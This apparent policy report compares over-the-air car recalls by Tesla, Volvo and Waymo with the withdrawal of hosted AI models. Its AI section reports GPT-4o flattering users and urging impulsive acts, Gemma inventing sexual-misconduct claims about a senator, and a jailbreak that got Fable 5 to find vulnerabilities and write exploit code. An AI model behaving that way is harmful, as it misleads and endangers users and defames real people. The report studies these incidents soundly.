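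Many crashes never appear in the data. Tesla learns of crashes mostly when an air bag or another explosive safety device, such as a seatbelt tensioner, goes off, and only if the car still has a working antenna and mobile signal. According to NHTSA, an air bag goes off in only 18% of crashes reported to the police. The agency found that Tesla's cars had not reported some crashes that happened with Autopilot on. Tesla's published comparison of safety with and without Autopilot counts only crashes in which one of these devices went off.

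For the same reason, NHTSA did not base its defect finding on crash rates. Most other carmakers learn of crashes from customers' claims, so their totals are not comparable with Tesla's. The agency relied instead on how individual crashes happened, including how long the hazard was visible and what the driver did. That is good evidence that drivers weren't paying attention, but it doesn't show that a driver with Autopilot crashes more often than the same driver without it. Tesla could accept all of NHTSA's crash reviews and still argue that Autopilot makes driving safer overall. Settling this would require complete crash counts for driving with and without Autopilot on the same types of road.

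NHTSA also asked for the weekly number of hands-on-wheel warnings. Warnings are much more frequent than crashes, so a change would show up sooner, but it would be hard to interpret because a rise could mean either that drivers had become less attentive or that the car had become stricter. NHTSA's question about the time between the last warning and each collision is more promising. If drivers were warned shortly before impact and still didn't react, the warnings were ineffective, and if they got no warning, the system had again failed to notice that they weren't paying attention.

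### The power steering recall

The evidence that the update worked is much better for the power steering recall, 25V092. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V-092* (2025), excess voltage could overstress parts on a circuit board in the electric motor system that makes the steering wheel easier to turn. The fault affected some Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2023 model year. A moving car kept its power assistance until it stopped. After that, the wheel still worked but took more effort to turn, which could surprise a driver at an intersection.

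NHTSA opened an investigation in July 2023, after owners complained of heavy steering or a wheel that would not turn. On October 19, 2023, Tesla began sending a software update that prevents the excess voltage from damaging the board. Tesla did not call this a recall until January 2025, after a regulator outside the United States had concluded that the fault needed one. By then, 99% of the affected US cars had the software. Tesla's *Revised Chronology of the Defect Determination for SB-25-00-004* states that the recall was not a response to NHTSA's investigation.

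The agency closed the investigation in June 2026. It did so in view of the recall, according to *US safety agency ends power steering probe into 376,000 Tesla EVs*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. BASENOR's *NHTSA Closes Tesla Power Steering Probe After OTA Fix* (2026), a post on a vendor's blog, adds that complaints from owners had fallen after the update. A vendor's blog is a weak source, but the agency's own records also suggest that complaints fell. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024) for the steering case shows 115 complaints from owners when the agency upgraded the investigation on February 1, 2024. Its *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) lists 128. If the two lists count complaints the same way, owners filed 115 in roughly the first year after Tesla built the earliest of these cars, and only 13 in the next 29 months.

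Some of the fall in complaints would probably have happened without the update. News of the investigation in the summer of 2023 may have prompted owners to complain, and their interest would then have faded. Many of the vulnerable cars may also have already failed and been given new parts. Tesla estimated that 1% of the 376,241 cars, or about 3,800, had the defect, and it had received 3,012 warranty claims by January 2025. Still, complaints fell steeply, from about ten a month to one every two months, which is consistent with the update preventing the failure.

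The same test would not work for Autosteer. Tesla found only nine warranty claims that might relate to the Autosteer defect in two million cars, because a driver who has become inattentive doesn't notice a fault or ask a dealer to fix it. Falling complaints are good evidence that a fix worked when drivers notice the steering failing, but the Autosteer recall had hardly any complaints to begin with.

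NHTSA also sometimes closes a case without concluding that a fix worked. In April 2026 it ended an investigation of Actually Smart Summon, which lets Tesla owners move a parked car by phone. It had reports of about 100 crashes, mostly with parked cars, garage doors and gates, and none with injuries. Tesla had released several updates to improve obstacle detection, and the agency decided the crashes were too rare and too minor to justify further action, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). The month before, it had moved its investigation of Full Self-Driving to the engineering analysis stage and widened it to about 3.2 million vehicles.

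### Software fixes that had to be repeated

Defects in code are usually easier to fix than misuse, but carmakers still get some fixes wrong. In May 2025 Volvo recalled 413,151 cars because the rearview camera image might not appear. By December it had recalled the same number again to install new software, according to AutoSoftToday's *2025 Automotive Software Recalls*, an analysis by a consultant to the car industry. The first recall (25V282) had reached 92.56% completion, but cars with its update also needed the new one, so completion of the second recall (25V908) started from zero.

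These two recalls also account for most of Volvo's sudden rise in NHTSA's count of over-the-air recalls. Together they cover 826,302 vehicles, and the agency's total for Volvo in 2025 is 837,771. The count almost certainly includes the same cars twice. AutoSoftToday describes the second repair as another dealer visit, but if the over-the-air count includes both recalls, many owners could probably have downloaded the new software.

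Polestar issued three recalls, each with a software fix, for the same kind of camera fault. Recalls 24V477, 25V280 and 25V615 each covered all 27,816 Polestar 2 cars. According to its notice, the third recall, in September 2025, replaces the first two, and cars repaired under them need the new remedy.

Software can also be the wrong remedy. AutoSoftToday describes five Ford recalls, beginning in October 2022, over fuel injectors that could crack, leak and start a fire. The first three relied on software, and the fifth, which covered 694,271 vehicles, added new injectors. Software can detect a leak or reduce its consequences, but it can't repair a cracked injector. Ford issued another recall, 25V513, because an over-the-air update to the brakes of the electric Mustang Mach-E caused a loss of power brake assistance.

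AutoSoftToday counts 31 recalls in 2025 that repeated an earlier software repair, or 13.4% of the year's software recalls. That rate is doubtful because the same analysis attributes 45 such recalls to Ford alone. The individual cases are more informative than the total, and they show that a recall can have a completion rate above 90% and a remedy that the manufacturer later decides to replace. During the seven months between Volvo's two recalls, the records listed most owners' cars as repaired.

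With an over-the-air recall, the company can correct such a mistake by sending a second update almost as easily as the first. But these mistakes may become more likely if companies test less carefully because they know they can try again. AutoSoftToday suspects that this happened in some cases in 2025, but its only evidence is the repeat recalls. In the camera recalls, at least, drivers can easily notice a failed fix because the image is missing.

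### Why misuse is harder to fix

An engineer can reproduce a software fault, change the code and check whether the fault comes back. The corrected code works the same way whether or not the driver knows about it. In the Autosteer recall, the code did what Tesla had designed it to do. The hazard came from how drivers behaved while using it, so the update could reduce the hazard only if they changed their behaviour in response.

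The car can check whether the driver has a hand on the wheel or eyes pointed forward, but it can't observe attention directly, and drivers can pass both checks while thinking about something else. Missy Cummings, who studies how people interact with automated systems, said that once a car takes over the steering, the driver's brain has little left to do, and many drivers rely on the system too much. She said you can have your eyes on the road and still "be a million miles away in your head" (Fortune, 2024). She doesn't think any driver-monitoring technology can force people to pay attention.

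If she is right, the Autosteer remedy has a limit that better monitoring won't remove. The crashes before the recall support her argument, because the drivers had met Tesla's criteria. Stricter criteria should catch some drivers who would have passed before, such as those who touch the wheel only now and then. They are less likely to catch a driver who has learned to hold the wheel and look ahead without paying attention.

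Drivers can also adapt to a remedy. They can leave the single-pull setting off, cover the camera, or learn how little attention the car requires. An improvement to the system can even reduce safety if drivers watch the road less because the car makes fewer mistakes. This effect could take months to develop, and a test on the day of the update would miss it.

Software can still deal with misuse. Tesla could have sent an update that prevented Autosteer from working outside controlled-access highways, so that drivers could not have used it by itself on a road with cross traffic, like the one in Warrenton, however inattentive they were. NHTSA had listed off-highway use among the problems, but the remedy tried to discourage it through closer monitoring. A restriction would have taken away a feature that owners had paid for and that many used without incident, and it would have done nothing about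 inattention on highways.

A regulator can also verify a remedy more easily when it restricts a feature than when it warns users. NHTSA could check a restriction by driving an updated car onto an ordinary road and trying to turn Autosteer on. To check whether warnings work, it needs crash reports, mileages and an explanation of what drivers were doing. More than two years after opening the query, it has not published an answer.

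In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into the adequacy of a software fix that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had installed in 2,895 vehicles after they broke traffic rules around school buses, according to CBT News.

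## Recalls of driverless fleets run by one company

A robotaxi is a driverless taxi. The company that runs the service typically owns the cars and keeps them all connected, so it can update or stop every one of them. Passengers buy rides, not the cars, much as users of a hosted AI model get its answers but no copy of the model. This makes a robotaxi fleet the closest physical parallel to hosted AI. A robotaxi company can repair its cars without any customer having to act, whereas Tesla's buyers can put off an over-the-air update.

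Waymo, a unit of Google's parent company Alphabet, provides more than half a million robotaxi trips a week in the United States, according to WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026). In its recall reports to NHTSA, Waymo enters "No Dealers" and "No Owners" where a carmaker gives the dates of its letters to dealers and owners. It knows which software each car is running, so it can identify the affected cars exactly. It recalls software versions rather than cars. The "production dates" in its school bus recall, for example, are the release dates of the faulty software.

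### Six Waymo recalls

The table shows six recalls that Waymo filed between May 2025 and November 2026. The details of the last two come from The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) and Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). The rest come mostly from NHTSA's records.

| Recall | Vehicles | Defect | Fix on all cars | Recall filed |
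|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25E034 | 1,212 | Could hit gates, chains and similar barriers | In the software release of Nov 7, 2024 | May 12, 2025 |
| 25E084 | 3,067 | Drove past stopped school buses | Nov 17, 2025 | Dec 10, 2025 |
| 26E026 | 3,791 | Slowed but did not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads | Driving limits only, Apr 20, 2026 | May 6, 2026 |
| 26E035 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones | June 29, 2026 | June 12, 2026 |
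| 26E087 | 4,488 | Could move off after losing sight of an officer directing traffic | Nov 6, 2026 | Nov 19, 2026 |
| 26E086 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | None yet, freeway driving stopped | Nov 19, 2026 |

Every car had the new software 23 days before Waymo filed the school bus recall and 13 days before it filed the recall over officers directing traffic. The gap was longest for the recall over gates and chains, for which NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers only software older than a release Waymo had issued six months earlier. These recalls led to no further repairs, but they gave NHTSA a date from which to judge whether each fix worked.

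Among the recalls with finished fixes, the construction zone recall is the exception because Waymo reported it on June 12, four days before it began installing the update (NHTSA, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones*, 2026).

Because the company doesn't have to wait for owners to act, most of the delay is in developing the fix. Waymo needed 12 days to install the school bus update across the fleet and 13 days for the construction zone update. The fix for how its cars respond to officers directing traffic took much longer. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a Waymo car stopped for an officer on May 8, 2026, lost sight of the officer behind cross-traffic, moved forward and collided with another vehicle. Waymo began sending out updates in mid-September and finished in early November, six months after the crash.

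### The school bus recall

All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's cars usually stopped, but some then drove on too early. Waymo explained why in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software had a feature meant to keep the cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated August 20, 2025, changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. A car waiting for a school bus could then wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on while children might still be crossing.

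Waymo dates the first known case to September 22. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the agency opened an investigation on October 17 after media reports. Waymo's engineers found the cause that month, and the company installed new software in all affected cars between November 5 and 17. The update makes the cars prioritize staying stopped for a school bus over moving out of its way. Tanya Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo by email whether it would file a recall for the fix. Waymo's safety board decided to file one on December 2, after considering how often human drivers pass school buses illegally.

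The school district in Austin, Texas, whose buses carry cameras that film passing cars, reported in November 2025 that Waymo cars had committed 19 violations since the start of the school year. Five of them came after Waymo wrote to the district on November 5 to reassure it about the company's software updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* (2025). Those five are weak evidence against the fix, because Waymo was still installing it until November 17.

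A violation on December 1 is stronger evidence, because the district's police chief said the bus had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute before the Waymo passed it (Fox Business, *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*, 2025). By late January 2026 the district had counted 23 violations, and Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025 (Blad, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, 2026).

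Waymo filed its recall report nine days after the December incident, yet the report lists only 12 citations, the latest from November 14. The company and the district were probably counting different things. Waymo listed citations it had traced to one software fault, while the district counted every Waymo that passed a stopped bus, whatever the cause. An update that completely fixes that fault can still leave other causes in place.

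A case from January 12, 2026, shows another cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends changes, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children, then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

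The recall remedy could not have prevented this, because the car waited and moved off only after a person gave it a wrong answer. Better software might not have needed a person's answer, since the bus had its lights on and two stop arms extended. Five other vehicles passed the bus, which somewhat supports Waymo's argument that its cars handle school buses better than human drivers do. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause for this incident or the others in Austin.

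NHTSA closed its investigation and opened a recall query on November 6, 2026, because "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026). The update may still have made a difference, because the faulty software was in wide use for only about two months before the fix, while the period since then covers nearly a year and a larger fleet. If, to use invented numbers, Waymo's cars had illegally passed 20 school buses in the two months before the fix and 30 in the next eight months of school, most incidents would have come after the fix, but the monthly number would have fallen from ten to fewer than four.

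Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that only NHTSA and Waymo can do this calculation with real numbers, because the published file does not show the total. Austin's figures suggest that the update helped. The city's school district recorded 19 violations in roughly the first three months of the school year and four in the next two months, which included the winter holiday. But at least 14 of those 23 violations came before November 5, so for most of the incidents NHTSA counted to have come after the fix, the agency must know of many later ones elsewhere or after January.

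Waymo told Reuters that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of the period, and not every violation leads to a citation, as the first one Waymo identified did not. If the violations stopped in March, the improvement probably came from something Waymo did after the recall, because cars with the recall software were still passing buses in January.

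### Stopping the cars instead

Before the recall, the Austin school district asked Waymo not to drive while children were traveling to and from school. Waymo refused, according to the district's police chief. Stopping the cars at those hours would have prevented violations whether they were caused by the software, a remote assistant or something not yet identified. Waymo could have stopped every car at once, but it would have lost some of its busiest hours, and the district had no power to make it stop.

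California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can suspend a company's driverless permits with immediate effect, and it did this in 2023 to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. On October 2 a human-driven car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. The DMV suspended the permits on October 24, and two days later Cruise halted its driverless cars nationwide.

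The halt came three weeks after the crash but took effect almost immediately. The software that had made the car pull over stayed the same until November, when Cruise recalled 950 cars to address it. The DMV had also complained that Cruise withheld video of the dragging, which neither the halt nor the recall could resolve. Cruise never resumed its driverless taxi service, and General Motors stopped funding it in December 2024.

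Waymo has also restricted where and when its cars drive while it works on a fix. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and kept going, and the water swept it into a creek. The same day, Waymo barred the whole fleet from driving at times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) shows that Waymo did this with weather controls and changes to the cars' maps while still developing the final remedy.

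The restriction reached every car within a day, but it did not solve the problem. In May Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026). Some of those streets may have had lower speed limits than the recall covered.

The freeway recalls are the best test of whether an update or a halt lasts, because Waymo tried both more than once. In April 2026 it reviewed six incidents in Phoenix in which its cars had driven past ramp closure signs into construction zones, and it restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the fleet responded to closures. On May 18 seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report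 26E035* (2026) records that Waymo began resuming freeway driving on June 25 and that every driverless car had the new software by June 29.

Between October 1 and November 9, Waymo's cars had eleven more closed-lane incidents, none of which caused a collision or injury. On November 11 the DMV barred them from all California freeways, and Waymo then stopped driving on freeways in its other US markets too. The halt removes the danger on freeways while it lasts, but Waymo still has to get its cars to recognise closed lanes. The halt also makes some trips longer or impossible. Stopping cars can also be harmful. CBS News notes that Waymo's cars shut down during a power outage in San Francisco.

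The table suggests that single ownership nearly closes the completion gap, at least in fleets of a few thousand cars. Waymo reports that its school bus, construction zone and traffic officer updates each reached every car within a few weeks of the start of installation, while more than 20,000 cars in Tesla's largest recall still lack the remedy after two years. But updating every car did not settle whether the fixes worked. Waymo's cars were entering closed lanes again about three months after all of them had the construction zone update, and the school bus update is under review. For the gate and traffic officer updates, the filings give installation dates but no measure of the software's effect.

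Unlike a recall, the DMV's ban requires Waymo, before returning to California's freeways, to give the DMV evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

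## Records of hosted AI models withdrawn or rolled back

A company that hosts an AI model can withdraw it by changing which model answers on its own servers, whereas a robotaxi company has to update its cars. The next request then goes to the replacement or gets an error message. In June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, came close to an immediate, complete withdrawal when it cut off two models worldwide within hours of a US government order. More often, providers have withdrawn a model from some users or products and kept serving it to others.

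### What a provider can do after release

Before most of these cases happened, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, listed what a provider can do when a model turns out to be dangerous after release. The three researchers, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, were mainly concerned with catastrophes, such as a model that helps someone design a pathogen. Their five kinds of measure also suit smaller problems:

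- **User restrictions.** The provider blocks certain people or groups, or keeps the model only for an approved list.
- **Frequency limits.** It caps the number of requests, users or applications.
- **Capability restrictions.** It filters dangerous answers, shortens the text the model can take in at once, or retrains the model.
- **Use restrictions.** It bans the model from high-stakes work, or cuts it off from tools such as a web browser.
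- **Shutdown.** It takes the model off the market, disconnects the servers or destroys the model.

O'Brien and colleagues treat rollback as a fallback for customers who lose the newer version, alongside ordinary software and human staff, and not as a separate item on the list. They add that a provider may also have to withdraw several earlier versions if it can't tell whether they have the same fault.

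They also foresaw why providers might hesitate. Removing a model breaks the products customers have built on it, and some customers will then move to a competitor, which may be less careful. Others may have contracts that promise a minimum level of service. Partner companies may hold copies of the model, so the provider needs their cooperation. None of the measures works if anyone can download the model.

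Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic messages, and Meta withdrew its Galactica model after three days because it made things up. These earliest shutdowns were comparatively easy because few products depended on either system yet. O'Brien and colleagues worried that companies would be less willing to withdraw a model once many products relied on it.

### OpenAI's rollback of a GPT-4o update

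In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and the update made it sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the dates. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* reproduces a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that gives the order in which users got the old version back.

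| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | Began releasing the update |
| Friday, April 25 | Finished releasing it |
| Sunday, April 27 | Concluded that the model was misbehaving and, late that night, changed its standing instructions (the "system prompt") to reduce the harm |
| Monday, April 28 | Began a full rollback to the previous version |
| Tuesday, April 29 | Finished the rollback for free users and continued with paying users |

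The rollback took about 24 hours, which OpenAI says it needed to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. By May 2 all GPT-4o traffic in ChatGPT was going to the earlier version. ChatGPT had about 500 million active users, according to Neowin, and none of them had to install anything.

Most of the exposure came before the rollback began. If people used ChatGPT at a steady rate, and the update spread evenly over one day and was withdrawn evenly over another, the faulty version handled about half a day's worth of conversations while it was spreading, three days' worth while it was everywhere, and another half a day's worth during the rollback. An instant rollback would therefore have avoided only about an eighth of the exposure, whereas noticing the fault a day earlier would have avoided about a quarter.

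OpenAI missed the fault before release because it had no test for sycophancy. Its other test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in advance seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". Most of the delay in Waymo's recalls came from developing the fix, whereas OpenAI could restore the previous version and its delay came from recognising the problem.

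A previous version also has a track record, which a new patch lacks, but users may have tolerated its faults for longer. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* reports that doctors linked GPT-4o with psychotic delusions, and that in February 2026 a California judge consolidated 13 lawsuits over suicides, suicide attempts, mental breakdowns and at least one killing by ChatGPT users. The Human Line Project, a victim-support group, has collected about 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions, most involving GPT-4o. These cases don't establish how often the model caused harm, since it was very widely used and some of the people may already have been ill, but they suggest that undoing one bad update did not make GPT-4o safe.

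### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Paying customers objected, and the company reversed course within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. It restored the model for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) explains that these users had wanted more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to a new model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

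In its second attempt to withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT, OpenAI announced on January 29, 2026 that the model would leave on February 13. Different groups of users still lost it at different times. This timetable combines the company's announcements with its help page *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that customers set up for a particular job, and the API (application programming interface) lets other companies' software send requests to a model.

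| Who was using GPT-4o | When access ended |
|---|---|
| Free ChatGPT users | August 2025 |
| Paying ChatGPT users | February 13, 2026 |
| Business, Enterprise and Edu customers, inside custom GPTs | April 3, 2026 |
| Developers using the API | No date given, advance notice promised |

Accounts differ on whether safety was the reason for GPT-4o's retirement. OpenAI said it retired the model because newer ones had caught up in personality and creativity and hardly anyone still used it. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI officials said in internal meetings that they found the model's potential for harm hard to contain and preferred to move users to safer alternatives. Both accounts can be true, since they give compatible reasons. If the Journal is right, OpenAI considered the model risky but left it available to paying users for about six months after first trying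 to remove it.

Continued access through the API matters less if the danger came mainly from long, intimate conversations in ChatGPT. A developer who uses GPT-4o to sort invoices is unlikely to be harmed that way, but a developer can also build a companion chatbot on it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reported that users were trying to build their own replacements, and the API would have let them use the original model.

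### Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It released Mythos 5 the same day to a small number of vetted organisations for defensive cybersecurity work. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the company received an export control order at 5:21 pm Eastern time on June 12 requiring it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

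According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company turned both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An order that on its face affected only some users therefore became a worldwide withdrawal. O'Brien and colleagues had recommended targeted measures because they do less damage than a shutdown, but a provider can use them only if it can identify the people to target.

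Anthropic said it had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to NDTV's *90 Minutes To Shutdown*. AI Central's newsletter post *Grounded* reports that by 9:59 pm, API requests to either model were returning errors that directed customers to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The post is the only source for that time, and it gets the weekdays of these events wrong. If the time is right, the withdrawal took at most four hours and 38 minutes. By comparison, Waymo needed 12 days to update about 3,000 cars, and Tesla's Autosteer fix had reached nine in ten cars after more than three months.

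The government became concerned after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). Their prompts got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. To fix this, Anthropic added a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases and sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8.

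Every user of the returning model gets the new classifier, so completion is not a problem. The 99% figure measures how effective the remedy is, which regulators rarely know for car recalls. However, it covers only one technique and comes from the company. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic also says that no safeguard is likely to stop every jailbreak. The new classifier wrongly blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

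Whether withdrawing Fable 5 improved safety depends on what the hazard was. Anthropic tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and those models stayed in use. If the jailbreak was the whole problem, the withdrawal left attackers with equivalent tools. Anthropic was defending its own product, but others could repeat its tests.

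The government's case is harder to assess because the order gave no details. Business Standard's *Fable 5 shutdown exposes geopolitics of AI access, risks of dependence* cites reports that officials also feared that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, and that foreign developers could copy the model's abilities by training on its answers. A shutdown stops that kind of copying once it takes effect.

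On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations. It lifted the controls on June 30, and users got Fable 5 back on July 1. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that it was unclear what had changed to address the Commerce Department's concerns, particularly about access by foreign nationals.

### Withdrawals from one country or one product

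Providers can restrict access by country more easily than by nationality. In 2023 OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy after an order from the country's data protection authority. O'Brien and colleagues cite the block as a sign that AI companies already had some of the tools they recommend. A geographic block relies on where a connection appears to come from, so users can get around it with a virtual private network, which routes the connection through another country. A provider that turned away every connection that appeared to come from Italy could still be serving people there. Its records would list them as users in other countries, making the block look more complete than it was.

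In late 2025, Google withdrew Gemma, a family of AI models, from one product, AI Studio, a website where developers try out models. *Google Suspends Gemma AI After Defamation Incident Involving U.S. Senator* (OECD, 2025) reports that Gemma generated false allegations of sexual misconduct against Senator Marsha Blackburn. *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2025) adds that the model supported its claims with links to made-up news articles.

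Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, explaining that non-developers had been asking the model factual questions there, which the company had never intended (quoted in Android Central's *Google shelves Gemma AI after it spat out a bogus claim*). AI Studio required users to declare that they were developers, but evidently some who did so were not.

Gemma stayed available to developers through the API, according to Android Authority's *Google's AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025). Google had therefore restricted easy access to the model without withdrawing it. An application built on Gemma could still repeat the same falsehood to the public, and Google could not take back copies that people had already downloaded. On November 21 Blackburn wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to complain that the company had not meaningfully responded to her concerns.

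Google described the problem as the model reaching the wrong audience, and the scope of the withdrawal matched that description. For Blackburn, the problem was the false claim, which could reach the public by any route. As with Tesla's Autosteer recall, how complete the action looks depends on how the company defines the defect.

### How a withdrawn version keeps running

In all these cases the provider could have turned off every copy of the model that it hosted. For several reasons, an old version may keep running on servers that the provider or its partners control.

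A model withdrawn from one product can stay in use elsewhere, most simply through a pinned version. A business customer that uses the API often chooses a fixed version of a model because it has tested its product with that version and doesn't want the answers to change overnight. The customer keeps that version until it switches or the provider turns it off. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, software that called the model through the API kept working.

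Customers have good reason to pin a model version, since even a better model can break a product tuned to an older one. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of a provider that reduces the amount of text a model accepts, which would make any prompt over the new limit fail. A provider that moves all its customers to a safer version at once may introduce errors into products it has never seen.

Large customers also get longer transitions. Organisations whose work depends on an earlier model can switch on selected older models for a limited period, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. OpenAI says on its help page that it will give advance notice before retiring models from the API, but doesn't say how much. Long notice is sensible when a model is merely old, but the same timetable would leave a dangerous model in service for weeks or months.

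Customers can buy access to Claude models directly from Anthropic or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. When Fable 5 came back on July 1, Anthropic restored it on its own products first and promised to re-enable it on the three partner clouds "as quickly as possible". Restoring the model on those clouds evidently required separate action. Withdrawing a model from them may require it too, although Anthropic doesn't say when Fable 5 went offline on each one on June 12.

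A provider's ability to withdraw a model also depends on who runs it. Some partners only pass requests on to the provider, which can then refuse them. Others run a copy themselves, and the provider must rely on them to stop it. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that AI companies require such partners to comply with any decision to withdraw a model, and that the companies keep a record of everyone who hosts a copy. Few outsiders could check whether they do, because the terms between AI companies and cloud companies are mostly private.

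Contracts with customers can also slow a withdrawal, because they may promise that a model will be available for a minimum share of the time or that the provider will fix outages within a set period. O'Brien and colleagues warn that such terms could push a company to restart a dangerous model too early, and they suggest an exception for emergencies. They also want contracts to require customers in safety-critical fields to have a backup ready. Customers may get no warning of a withdrawal, as happened with the Fable 5 order.

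A withdrawn model can also remain in use inside another product. OpenAI's voice mode didn't change when the company retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, because voice mode uses a different model with a "similar base", according to the help page. Customers may also have fine-tuned a model (trained it further on their own data), and each variant can inherit the original's fault. The US order named both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. If it had named only Fable 5, the same underlying model would have kept running as Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards.

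Withdrawing a model prevents further harmful answers but doesn't retract those it has already given, such as a pathogen design or a list of vulnerabilities. The closest thing to a remedy is to find out who received them. Anthropic had required customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days, partly so that it could investigate jailbreaks. Some customers disliked the policy.

### A completion rate for hosted models

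A provider could calculate how complete a withdrawal is from its records of which model version answered each request. The share of all its daily requests that the withdrawn version no longer answers would be a misleading measure, because it includes requests that other models were already answering. If a provider handles a billion requests a day and the faulty version answers 100 million of them, the provider could report 90% completion before it had begun the withdrawal.

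A better measure compares the version's traffic with its own traffic before the withdrawal:

completion rate = 100 × (1 − requests the withdrawn version serves today ÷ requests it served on a typical day before the withdrawal)

This example applies the formula, using invented figures, to a version that receives 100 million requests a day. The provider removes it from its chat app at once but lets API and cloud customers move off it at their own pace.

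| Daily requests to the withdrawn version (millions) | Before | Day 1 | Day 30 | Day 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own chat app | 70 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Provider's API | 20 | 18 | 8 | 1 |
| Partner clouds | 10 | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 28 | 14 | 3 |
| Completion rate | 0% | 72% | 86% | 97% |

The provider could truthfully announce on day 1 that it had withdrawn the model from its app, even though 28 million requests a day still went to the model. The result would also differ if the provider counted customers instead of requests. Suppose that 4,000 of its 5,000 business customers (80%) had switched by day 30. Business requests fell by only 53%, from 30 million to 14 million, because the largest customers were the slowest to switch. Neither percentage shows how many people use those customers' products.

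A count of requests has an advantage over the count for cars, which relies on manufacturers' deductions for scrapped vehicles. The provider has nothing to deduct, because a customer who has stopped using a model sends no requests and poses no risk through it.

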